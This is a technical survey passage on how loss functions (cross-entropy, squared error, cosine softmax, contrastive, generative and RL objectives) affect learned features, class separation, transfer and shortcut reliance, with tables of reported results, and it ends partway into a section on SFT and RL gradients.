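Researchers can also study a loss on natural data without knowing which features the data contain. They train the same network several times on a standard benchmark, changing only the loss, and compare the resulting models. The choice of loss usually has a small effect on accuracy, but it can have a large effect on the network's features, which shows up when researchers reuse those features for a different task.

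### Squared error in place of cross-entropy

In 2020, when nearly everyone trained classifiers with cross-entropy, Hui and Belkin replaced it with squared error on 28 tasks from language, speech and vision. Their models included BERT, then a standard language model for classifying text, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. They kept the architectures and settings that earlier papers had reported for cross-entropy, changing only the learning rate and, for most tasks with many classes, the scaling of the loss. They averaged each result over five random starts.

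Squared error did at least as well as cross-entropy in 22 of the 28 tasks, including 12 of the 14 language tasks and 7 of the 8 speech tasks. Most differences were small, and at least five of the 22 were ties. The largest gain from squared error was on a set of only 3,700 sentence pairs, where a recurrent network's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.2%. The largest drop was on ImageNet, where an EfficientNet's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 74.6%, though ResNet-50 reached about 76% there with either loss. The tasks were not all independent, since some speech models were counted twice, once for word errors and once for character errors. Still, the inherited settings should have favoured cross-entropy, so the results are good evidence that squared error was a workable loss for classifiers of that period.

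The scaling can greatly affect accuracy. For 1,000 classes, Hui and Belkin gave the correct class's term 15 times the usual weight and raised its target from 1 to 30. In *Exploring the Role of Loss Functions in Multiclass Classification* (Demirkaya, Chen and Oymak, 2020), a network trained with plain squared error stayed below 20% test accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It fitted the training set perfectly when only 25 of the classes were used. Squared error penalizes every output that differs from its target, and 99 of the 100 targets are zero, so a network that outputs zero everywhere already meets nearly all of them. Giving the correct class about ten times the weight raised test accuracy to around 65%.

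The task closest to language-model pretraining was predicting the next piece of Wikipedia text from 204 options. Hui and Belkin did not rescale the loss for this task, and squared error did slightly worse than cross-entropy, with 76.7% accuracy against 77.5%. Current language models choose among far more options, so these results are weak evidence about which loss would suit them.

Later tests on images found no accuracy advantage for squared error. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) tuned both losses for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and got 77.2% accuracy with squared error and 77.0% with cross-entropy, not a significant difference. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) trained an older type of network on 100 ImageNet classes and got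 86.0% with squared error and 87.4% with cross-entropy. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves that classifiers trained with squared error can learn quickly from data if the classes are clearly distinct, and presents this as some support for Hui and Belkin's finding.

### Nine objectives on ImageNet

Besides measuring ImageNet accuracy, Kornblith and colleagues tested how well the learned features worked on other datasets. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each of nine objectives, tuning each objective's settings on held-out ImageNet images. Then they froze the networks, took the outputs of the last hidden layer as features, and trained a new linear classifier on those features for each of eight other image datasets. One was Stanford Cars, where the task is to identify a car's model. The new classifier can do well only if the frozen features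 distinguish one car model from another.

They also measured class separation, which they define as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their features. The numerator is the average distance between images of the same class, and the denominator is the average over all pairs. The index is 0 if images of the same class are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the features of all images in each class point in exactly the same direction.

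| Objective | How it differs from softmax cross-entropy | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen features | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | Moves some of the target probability to the wrong classes | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | Treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
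| Dropout | Randomly removes last-layer features during training | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% | 91.2% |
| Logit normalisation | Rescales the logits to a fixed length | 77.8% | 0.517 | 45.4% | 91.2% |
| Extra weight penalty | Penalises large weights in the final layer more strongly | 77.7% | 0.572 | 50.3% | 91.5% |
| Logit penalty | Penalises the squared logits | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | Uses only the angles between features and class weights | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
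| Squared error | Pulls each logit towards a fixed target | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Cross-entropy had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet, but its frozen features were the best for Cars and most of the other datasets. Cosine softmax was 0.9 points more accurate than cross-entropy on ImageNet but 24 points less accurate on Cars. Squared error matched cross-entropy on ImageNet, but its features gave only a quarter of cross-entropy's accuracy on Cars. Comparing the two losses by ImageNet accuracy alone, as Hui and Belkin did, does not reveal this difference. Kornblith and colleagues found the same pattern with a second architecture and on chest X-rays.

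The logit penalty is a multi-class version of spectral decoupling, which reduced reliance on shortcuts in Colored MNIST and CelebA. Here it lowered the score on Cars by 12 points. A penalty can therefore make a model less dependent on a shortcut in one task while making its features less useful for others.

Greater class separation can help when the new task's classes overlap with the training classes. When Kornblith and colleagues discarded the final layer and relearned the original 1,000 ImageNet classes from 40,000 images, cross-entropy features did worst, and features with greater separation did much better. They conclude that features with greater separation are overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images. Results on the Oxford Pets dataset fit this explanation. Twenty-five of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes, and it was the only transfer dataset on which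 slightly greater separation consistently helped.

### Which layers the loss changes

To find where the networks differed, Kornblith and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two layers represent the same inputs. One cannot simply compare neurons, because two networks may encode the same information in different neurons. CKA compares relations between inputs instead. For each layer, one subtracts the average features and then makes a table of the inner products between every pair of inputs. If the two tables are $A$ and $B$, then

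$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} B_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is high if both layers place cats near dogs and far from lorries, whichever neurons they use. Rotating all the features or scaling them by the same factor does not change CKA.

Networks trained with nine different losses had similar representations through most of their layers and differed consistently only in the last third. In the last hidden layer, about 93% of activations were non-zero under cross-entropy, compared with less than 25% under squared error, cosine softmax and logit normalisation. The earlier layers probably detect edges, textures and simple shapes that are useful under any of these losses.

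Full fine-tuning, which continues training all the layers on the new task, almost eliminated the differences. All nine objectives then scored between 91.2% and 91.8% on Cars, and their averages over the eight datasets ranged from 85.1% to 86.4%. Most of the remaining gap came from scene recognition, where cosine softmax scored 56.9% and cross-entropy 63.4%. Fine-tuning changes the late layers most, and those are the layers where the losses differ. Squared error therefore did poorly on Cars before fine-tuning because its late layers had discarded information that the earlier layers could still supply, not because the whole network had failed to learn useful features.

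All these networks are moderately sized image classifiers trained on human labels. Kornblith and colleagues suggest that larger datasets with more classes might reduce the conflict between accuracy and transfer, partly because they would share more classes with later tasks.

Evidence from other kinds of data is harder to compare. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) tests six losses on models that classify cells by their gene activity. Some rare cell types remained hard to identify with all six. For one of these types, a cross-entropy model's own classifier scored zero, but a new linear classifier trained on the same model's features scored 0.175. The features contained a signal that the final layer had not used, much as in the Dominoes experiment. However, the new classifier had the advantage of weighting every class equally and learning from part of the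 test set.

### Whether class separation causes poor transfer

Across the nine objectives, class separation and average transfer accuracy had a rank correlation of -0.93. But the objectives differ in many ways, so something other than class separation could explain the differences in transfer. Kornblith and colleagues therefore varied a single setting of cosine softmax, the temperature $\tau$, which divides the cosine between an image's features and each class's weights before the softmax.

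A higher temperature forces the features of a class closer together. To give the correct class a probability of 0.9 against 999 equally plausible alternatives, its logit must lead by about 9.1. At a temperature of 0.01, a cosine lead of 0.09 is enough. At 0.08, the lead must be 0.73, so the features must point much more directly at their class's weights.

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen features |
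|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% |
| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.693 | 33.3% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% |

From 0.04 upwards, ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, while separation kept rising and transfer kept falling. At 0.02, the cosine softmax network was close to the ordinary cross-entropy network on all three measures, even though the two losses have different formulas. This is strong evidence that separation, or something that changes with it, matters more than which loss is used.

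The ranking of objectives also depends on how they are tuned. Kornblith and colleagues chose each objective's settings for ImageNet accuracy. If they had chosen them for transfer to Cars, cosine softmax could have beaten cross-entropy, 62.9% to 60.3%.

The temperature experiment still changes the loss, and separation only as a result. Harun and colleagues intervened more directly by adding a penalty that pushes each image's features away from those of its nearest neighbour in the batch. With a VGG17 image network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, this reduced the average error on eight transfer datasets by 2.7 percentage points. Their full method also changed how the network normalises its features and added extra layers before the classifier. They measured the remaining spread within classes relative to the spread between them, so a higher number means less collapse:

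| Network | Spread, standard training | Spread, full method | Transfer error, standard training | Transfer error, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 49.5% | 41.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.11 | 1.76 | 49.4% | 47.7% |
| Small vision transformer | 2.47 | 5.77 | 52.7% | 52.6% |

In the vision transformer, the relative spread more than doubled but transfer did not improve. Harun and colleagues also trained VGG17 with their method under both losses. The spread was nearly the same, 2.18 with cross-entropy and 2.27 with squared error, but the transfer errors were 41.9% and 59.6%. Differences in this measure of collapse cannot explain that gap. The comparison covers only one architecture, and Harun and colleagues found squared error sensitive to its settings, so poor tuning may explain part of the gap.

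One likely reason for the mixed results is that an index of spread measures how much features vary, but not why. Features of cars could vary within a class because of the car's model or because of the lighting, and only the first kind of variation would help on Stanford Cars. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) makes a related distinction for models trained without labels, in which few-shot transfer depends on low variation along the directions that separate the new classes rather than low variation overall.

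Changing the loss can also remove information about how classes relate to each other. According to *Label Smoothing++* (2025), label smoothing places classes at equal distances, whereas ordinary training keeps similar classes closer together. Class separation could be the same in both cases.

*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical account of why features fit the training classes. It analyses a two-layer network after a single gradient step on squared error. With two training classes, the network's features are approximately the original random features plus a learned part that depends on the input $x$ only through $\beta \cdot x$, where $\beta$ points along the average difference between the classes. In a network trained to tell cats from dogs, for example, the learned part is identical for two models of car with the same value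 of $\beta \cdot x$. Two new classes become easier to separate if they fall on opposite sides of the boundary between the training classes, and harder if they fall on the same side.

In experiments with larger networks, Yoo and colleagues found that adding training classes related to the new task improved the clustering of unseen classes, while adding unrelated ones did not. The theory covers only one training step and does not compare losses, but it explains how the same features can help with one new task and fail on another.

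*When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) describes two earlier findings that seem to conflict. Work from 2022 showed that neural collapse carries over to new classes, which would help transfer, while work from 2023 found that limiting collapse during pretraining improved transfer. Both can be true if reducing variation within classes a little removes irrelevant variation, but reducing it too much removes useful variation. In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), models trained to give images of the same class similar features transferred best with a moderate amount of variation within classes.

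Ordinary training on large datasets rarely reaches complete collapse, so collapse is probably not the problem there. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites measurements in which the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 on handwritten digits but above 1 on a subset of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse during standard training on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments or MultiNLI.

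Higher accuracy may not require tighter classes. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, show that label smoothing of strength $\alpha$ adds the following term to cross-entropy, where $z_y$ is the correct class's logit and $\bar z$ is the average logit:

$$\alpha\,(z_y - \bar z)$$

This term pushes the correct logit down even when a wrong class is ahead, which makes the mistake worse. The proposed replacement penalises the largest logit, whichever class it belongs to. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer reached 74.2% with plain cross-entropy, 75.9% with label smoothing and 76.1% with the new penalty. The new penalty also reportedly preserves more variation within classes and improves transfer. If that holds more widely, the conflict between accuracy and transfer in the nine-objective comparison is partly a result of which objectives people had tried.

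### Rewarding variety within classes

Maximal coding rate reduction is an objective designed to separate classes without collapsing them. It comes from a line of research that treats learning as compression, which Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) develop in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. Training maximises

$$\tfrac12 \log\det\!\Big(I + \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2} ZZ^\top\Big) - \sum_y \frac{n_y}{2n} \log\det\!\Big(I + \frac{d}{n_y\epsilon^2} Z_y Z_y^\top\Big)$$

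Here $Z$ contains the $d$-dimensional features of all $n$ examples, each scaled to length 1, and $Z_y$ contains those of the $n_y$ examples in class $y$. Each log-determinant estimates the information needed to record a set of features to precision $\epsilon$, and grows as the features spread over more directions. The objective rewards spread across the whole dataset and penalises spread within each class.

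The objective can still favour variety within classes. Suppose there are two equally common classes, four feature dimensions and a precision of 0.2. If each class collapses to one direction, perpendicular to the other's, the objective is 1.62. If each class instead divides its examples evenly between two directions, with all four directions perpendicular, the objective rises to 2.58. The class separation index falls from 1 to one third, roughly the value Kornblith and colleagues measured for cross-entropy on ImageNet.

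*Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2020) sets out the rate reduction objective, and *ReduNet* (2021) compares it with cross-entropy on standard networks such as ResNets. The features learned with rate reduction were much more diverse, as measured by their singular values. *ReduNet* also argues that the objective makes training less dependent on labels, which should help when some are wrong, though the 2020 paper had left open why the objective tolerates wrong labels. Diverse features do not necessarily transfer well, and repeating the frozen-feature test on Cars with this objective would show more directly whether these do.

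More diverse features can still be shortcuts. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on Waterbirds with rate reduction. The model correctly classified 57.1% of landbirds on water backgrounds and only 10.9% of waterbirds on land. They did not report a matching cross-entropy run. Puli and colleagues got much better results on Waterbirds with cross-entropy, but they used pretrained networks, so their results do not show that rate reduction is worse.

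Zhou, Bi and colleagues also prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to the best value of the objective while relying entirely on an unstable feature. Suppose a stable feature always matches the label and a shortcut matches it 99% of the time. With two feature dimensions and a precision of 0.2 for both, the stable feature reaches the objective's maximum of 1.29 and the shortcut reaches 1.09. If the shortcut's link to the label reverses, its value stays at 1.09, but the original classifier is wrong 99% of the time. The stable feature still has the higher value, and the proof does not establish which feature gradient descent would learn.

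Cross-entropy has a similar weakness. On the same data, always guessing 50% gives a loss of 0.693, the best predictor that uses only the shortcut gets 0.056, and a predictor that uses the stable feature can reach zero. So the shortcut alone achieves 92% of the possible reduction in loss.

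## Comparing supervised, contrastive and generative objectives

Replacing cross-entropy with squared error changes how predictions are scored, but the supervised task is still to predict an image's label. Contrastive and generative objectives change the task itself. A contrastive objective rewards matching two altered copies of the same image, and a generative objective rewards assigning the image itself a high probability.

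The usual contrastive loss, InfoNCE, is cross-entropy with images in place of classes. If $h(x)$ is the network's representation of an image, $x^+$ an altered copy of it and $x_j$ the other images in the batch, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{-\|h(x)-h(x^+)\|^2/\tau}}{e^{-\|h(x)-h(x^+)\|^2/\tau} + \sum_j e^{-\|h(x)-h(x_j)\|^2/\tau}}$$

A contrastive loss is low when the features of two altered copies of the same image are close together and the features of other images are far away. The temperature $\tau$ sets the scale for closeness. Nobody has to label the images, because the alterations supply the targets.

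Supervised, contrastive and generative objectives require very different amounts of information about an image. For a small colour photograph of a cat on a lawn, a supervised model needs at most 10 bits to choose among 1,000 labels, and a contrastive model needs 9 bits to pick out an altered copy of the photograph from 512 candidates. A generative model has to describe every pixel, which takes thousands of bits even with good compression. A classifier can reach a low loss by detecting either the whiskers or the lawn, while a generative model has to account for both. A contrastive model needs features that distinguish the photograph from others and persist when it is altered.

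### What a contrastive model may discard

In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) calculate an optimal representation for three simple alterations. The first slides the image sideways, wrapping it around at the edges. The second changes the brightness and contrast, and the third blurs all detail finer than some limit. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. One optimal representation lists the strengths of some of these waves, each divided by its average strength in the dataset, and rescales the list to length 1.

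A strip of four pixels with brightnesses 6, 2, 1 and 3 shows why this works. It contains a slow wave, which rises and falls once across the strip, and a fast wave, which alternates from pixel to pixel. The slow wave's strength is $(6-1)^2 + (2-3)^2 = 26$, and the fast wave's is $(6-2+1-3)^2 = 4$.

| Alteration | Resulting strip | Slow wave | Fast wave | What a model of the cat photograph may discard |
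|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 2, 1, 3 | 26 | 4 | |
| Slide by one pixel | 3, 6, 2, 1 | 26 | 4 | Where the cat is |
| Brighten by 10 | 16, 12, 11, 13 | 26 | 4 | How bright the picture is |
| Double the contrast | 12, 4, 2, 6 | 104 | 16 | How strong the contrast is |
| Blur | 5.5, 2.5, 0.5, 3.5 | 26 | 0 | Individual hairs |

Sliding and brightening leave both strengths unchanged, and rescaling the list cancels the effect of contrast. Blurring removes the fast wave, so a network that has to match blurred copies with sharp ones does best to ignore it. Without the blur, the fast wave would be as good a feature as any other. (With all the alterations at once, this tiny strip has nothing left to represent, but a photograph has thousands of frequencies.)

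The representation also loses information that the alterations leave unchanged. For example, the strip (3, 1, 2, 6) and its mirror image have the same two strengths, although none of the alterations flips the image. In a photograph, the strengths leave out how the waves line up, which determines much of the shape of objects. The loss also doesn't determine which waves to keep, because any set below the blur limit gives the same optimal value. Torralba and Weiss found that the path gradient descent takes influences which optimum a network reaches.

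If the alterations include noise or a gentler blur, they always have some effect on the output of the small network that Torralba and Weiss analyse. The best weights then favour waves whose strength changes least, relative to how much it varies between images. For a blur that multiplies a wave's height by $b$, this relative change is $(1-b^2)^2$. It is 0 for an untouched wave, 0.56 for one that the blur halves, and 1 for one that it removes.

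In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) prove a similar rule without assuming that the features are waves. They study a simplified contrastive objective that requires a representation's $r$ features to be uncorrelated and equally variable. Its optimum keeps the $r$ features that are most consistent between two altered views. For a yes-or-no feature that is equally often yes and no, consistency is twice the rate at which the views agree, minus 1. Suppose two views of a face agree on whether the person is smiling 99% of the time, but strong colour changes reduce their agreement on hair colour to 60%. The consistencies are 0.98 and 0.2, so the optimum leaves out hair colour if enough other features score above 0.2. A larger representation or milder colour changes could preserve it.

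A feature can be consistent between views and still be a shortcut. Most crops of the cat photograph show some lawn, so the contrastive objective does not train the network to ignore the lawn.

Torralba and Weiss tested their theory by training networks with a single convolutional layer on six synthetic and three real image datasets. The filters became waves, as predicted. These features improved recognition on CIFAR-10, but most of the improvement came from equalising the strengths of different frequencies, which a standard statistical method does about as well without training a network. The exception was a modern set of alterations, with flips, crops of random size and shape, and more complex colour changes, which produced localised filters that captured more than the theory describes. The theory therefore accounts better for what simple alterations remove than for why the best contrastive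 models work.

### Changing only the contrastive loss

Two networks trained on the same images and alterations can still differ because their contrastive losses differ. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this with InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, which rewards similarity between matching copies and penalises squared similarity between other pairs. They recorded their predictions and decision rules before running the experiment.

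The predictions came from an idealised model with a finite number of inputs. Both losses lead a learner to estimate how much likelier two inputs are to be copies of each other than chance would suggest. InfoNCE exponentiates the similarity, so the similarity it learns is the logarithm of this ratio, apart from scale and an offset. The spectral loss fits the ratio directly. A squared distance $D$ under InfoNCE should therefore become

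$$2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2\tau)}\right)$$

under the spectral loss. At a temperature of 0.3, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 1.13, 1.62 and 1.93. This is more than a change of scale, because it compresses large distances more than small ones. But it preserves their order, so every image should keep the same nearest neighbours.

All nine main predictions held in the idealised model. With about 17 billion examples, 94 of 96 pairs of learners with different losses produced the same ordering of all the distances among eight test inputs.

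Shi and colleagues then trained real networks, all with the same architecture, on CIFAR-5m, a dataset of several million small synthetic images. For each loss, they trained 64 networks on 50,000 images and another 64 on 500,000. They then compared the networks' outputs on 2,048 new images using ten measures. Two networks counted as agreeing if they differed no more than pairs trained with the same loss in a pilot experiment.

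At 500,000 images, all pairs that shared a loss agreed on all ten measures, and all 64 pairs with different losses disagreed on all ten. Two InfoNCE networks shared on average 71.5% of an image's ten nearest neighbours, and two spectral networks shared 64.0%. An InfoNCE network and a spectral network shared only 31.3%, still far above the 0.5% expected by chance. Most of the predictions about the trained networks failed:

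| Prediction | Result at 500,000 images |
|---|---|
| Networks with different losses agree on neighbours and other measures of order nearly as often as those sharing a loss | 0 of 64 pairs agreed, against 32 of 32 |
| After the best order-preserving adjustment, they differ at most 1.5 times as much as networks sharing a loss | 3.2 times as much |
| An order-preserving curve explains at least half of the difference left by a straight-line fit | 15% |
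| InfoNCE networks at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.5 differ only in scale | 0 of 64 pairs met this test |

Networks with different losses differed in their relative distances, as predicted, but this result is uninformative because they differed in everything else too. The analysis could have detected the predicted curve. When Shi and colleagues applied that curve to an InfoNCE network's own similarities, their method attributed 100% of the remaining difference to the curve.

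The failures show that the theorem is a poor guide to these networks, but they don't refute it, because the networks violate its assumptions. For example, the networks have only 128 outputs, far fewer than the number of possible images.

It is less clear that the form of the loss causes the disagreement, because changing only the temperature of InfoNCE produced networks that disagreed on nine of the ten measures. The effective number of directions in the representation was about 68 for InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.2, 28 for InfoNCE at 0.5 and 12 for the spectral loss. Shi and colleagues suggest that the spectral loss may behave roughly like InfoNCE at a temperature of 1. If so, much of the disagreement may come from temperature, which engineers can tune within a single loss, as in the temperature experiment of Kornblith and colleagues. The comparison also used the networks' final outputs,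 and earlier layers might agree better, as they did when Kornblith and colleagues changed the supervised loss.

### Features that recur across objectives

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for what models have in common. They showed 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 vision models. For each model, they computed how similarly it represented every pair of photographs and broke these similarities into 50 dimensions. A dimension might have high values for animals, for example, or for red things. They paired each dimension with a counterpart in every other model. A dimension's universality is the average squared cosine between it and its counterparts, corrected for chance.

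Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, compared with a typical ceiling of 0.84 from repeated runs on the same model. People who looked at the photographs with the highest values on each dimension could interpret nearly all the most universal dimensions, and 80% of these involved the kind of object or another shared concept. They found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions. Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted neural activity in monkeys and human judgements of similarity.

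The best evidence about the objective's effect comes from 25 networks called Taskonomy models. They share the ResNet-50 architecture and the training images, but each learned a different task, such as removing noise, estimating depth or classifying objects. Mahner and colleagues compared 23 of them in four groups of tasks. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on 3D, geometric and 2D tasks. A network's task group explained an estimated 60% of the variation in average universality. But all the groups scored low, between 0.05 and 0.12, against a median of 0.22 for the full set of models. Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to how narrow the tasks are. The training images, which all show the insides of buildings, may also contribute.

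Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. This is compatible with a large effect of the objective among the Taskonomy models, although they state more broadly in their abstract that differences in objective do not explain universality. Two other comparisons found no statistically significant effect. Among ten ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without labels, those trained with contrastive methods had higher universality than the others (corrected p = 0.065). Among nine transformers trained on the same collection of images, those that learned to match images with captions had lower universality than those that matched altered images or did both (p = 0.43). Both estimated effects were large and the samples were small, so these results are weak evidence that the objective doesn't matter.

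The studies by Shi and Mahner measure different things. Shi and colleagues test whether two networks arrange a set of images in nearly the same way, using the similarity between networks that share a loss as the standard. Mahner and colleagues measure how often parts of one model's similarity structure recur, on average, in 161 others. Two networks could both have a dimension for animals and still disagree about which photographs are closest to a given cat. Two denoising networks could also agree almost perfectly with each other but have little in common with other models.

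Their results are also easy to reconcile. Mahner and colleagues found that a dimension's universality was almost unrelated to its contribution to the model's similarity structure. Models can therefore share recognisable concepts but still differ considerably in the distances between their representations, because of their model-specific dimensions.

### Comparisons of released models

Most of the 162 models differ in more than their objective. A released contrastive model may have been trained on different images from a supervised one, with different augmentations and for longer. Any of these could cause a difference between the two models.

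*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 released vision models on 23 datasets. For each dataset, it used CKA to measure how similarly every pair of models represented the images, then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. These similarities were more consistent across datasets among models trained without labels than among supervised models or models trained on images with captions. Architecture and size didn't appear to be major factors.

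This is a good reason not to judge the similarity of supervised models from a single dataset. It is weaker evidence that the objective causes the difference, because released models with different objectives often also differ in training data, architecture and size, as Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge.

Using the same data does not fully solve this problem. *Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures* (Cao, Kyriakides and Vrasidas, 2026) analysed questionnaires about 757 pairs of teachers and children. A contrastive model placed the right child among its ten best matches for a teacher 56% of the time, compared with 2% for principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method of compressing data. The contrastive model preserved four behavioural groups of children less well than PCA did, but the researchers had defined those groups by clustering the PCA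 results, which gave PCA an advantage. The two methods used different encoders as well as different objectives.

### Generative classifiers and shortcuts

A generative model can also classify. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) train a model of what the inputs in each class look like, $p(x \mid y)$, and choose the class that makes a new input most probable. For text, they put a marker for the class before the first word and train a language model as usual. To classify a new text, they try each marker and keep the one that gives the text the lowest loss. For images, they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures, and choose the class for which it removes the noise most accurately.

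They compared this method with ordinary cross-entropy on five benchmarks. Besides Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, these included Camelyon, which tests tissue classifiers on slides from a new hospital, and FMoW, which tests satellite-image classifiers on later years and different regions. They trained all the models from scratch and tuned them without information about the shortcuts. The figures are accuracies in per cent, first on data like the training set and then on the worst group or the new setting:

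| Benchmark | Cross-entropy, familiar data | Generative, familiar data | Cross-entropy, worst group or new setting | Generative, worst group or new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better on every worst group and in every new setting, but the objective was not the only difference. On images, the generative model was a diffusion network with 395 million parameters, while the smallest cross-entropy network was a ResNet-50 with 26 million. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, so size is an unlikely explanation, but the difference in architecture could still matter. On CelebA, cross-entropy with balanced classes reached 68.9% on the worst group, almost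 as high as the generative classifier, so class imbalance could explain most of the gap there.

On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers followed the same trend as the other classifiers, in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data also do better under the shift. They did better than their accuracy on familiar data would predict only on CelebA, CivilComments and possibly Camelyon.

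A further experiment on CivilComments isolates the objective much better. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of language model, with the same number of parameters, in three ways:

| What the model learns to predict | Accuracy on familiar data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label from the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The text from the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

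The gain appeared only when the model was trained to predict the text given the label; modelling the text alone didn't help. This is strong evidence that the objective changed how the model classified. But the 26-point gain overstates the practical advantage, since a different architecture trained with cross-entropy had already reached 53.3%. The generative model also lost almost 12 points of accuracy on familiar data. Some of its gain may come from labelling more comments toxic, which would raise accuracy on groups of toxic comments whatever features it used. Comparing the models when they label the same share of comments toxic would test this.

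Li and colleagues explain the advantage by gradient starvation. In the cross-entropy model, the gradient from comments that fit the shortcut soon almost vanished. In the generative model it stayed large, because a given text can always be made more probable. However, a large gradient could also come from learning details of the text unrelated to toxicity.

Their simplest example shows when the generative approach fails. The data resemble the planted dataset of Puli and colleagues, with a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, but the stable feature varies around +1 or -1 with standard deviation $\sigma$. The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class. It weights each feature by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. With unlimited data and $\sigma = 0.15$, a typical value of the stable feature adds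 $2/0.15^2 = 89$ to the score, and the shortcut adds 4.4. Scaling up the shortcut doesn't change these contributions, unlike in the max-margin solution.

At $\sigma = 0.6$, the stable feature's contribution falls to 5.6, only slightly more than the shortcut's 4.4. The classifier then gets only 63% of the exceptions right, though the stable feature alone would give 95%. In experiments with finite data, Li and colleagues also found that the generative classifier beat logistic regression at $\sigma = 0.15$ when the shortcut failed, but did worse at $\sigma = 0.6$ on both familiar data and the exceptions. The generative classifier favours features that vary little within a class, which helps only if the shortcut varies more than the stable feature.

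## Imitation and reinforcement learning objectives in language models

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to answer questions, follow instructions or solve problems. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers by minimizing a cross-entropy loss. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most questions have many acceptable answers, so two models can do equally well on the training task but differ in how they answer and in what else they can do.

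### The two gradients

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to a question, and $r(y)$ the reward for that answer. SFT on a given answer $y^*$ moves the parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^*)$. RL maximises the expected reward $J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, whose gradient, the policy gradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)$$

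In practice, training estimates this sum from a few sampled answers. Subtracting $J$ doesn't change the exact sum but makes the estimate less noisy. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the studies below, samples a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then multiplies each token's usual cross-entropy signal by the adjusted reward for the whole answer.

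Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that B and C are correct. The expected reward is then 0.4. One step changes the three logits in proportion to these numbers:

| Objective | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate C | -0.6 | -0.3 | +0.9 |
| Raise expected reward | -0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Imitate the model's own correct answers | -0.6 | +0.45 | +0.15 |

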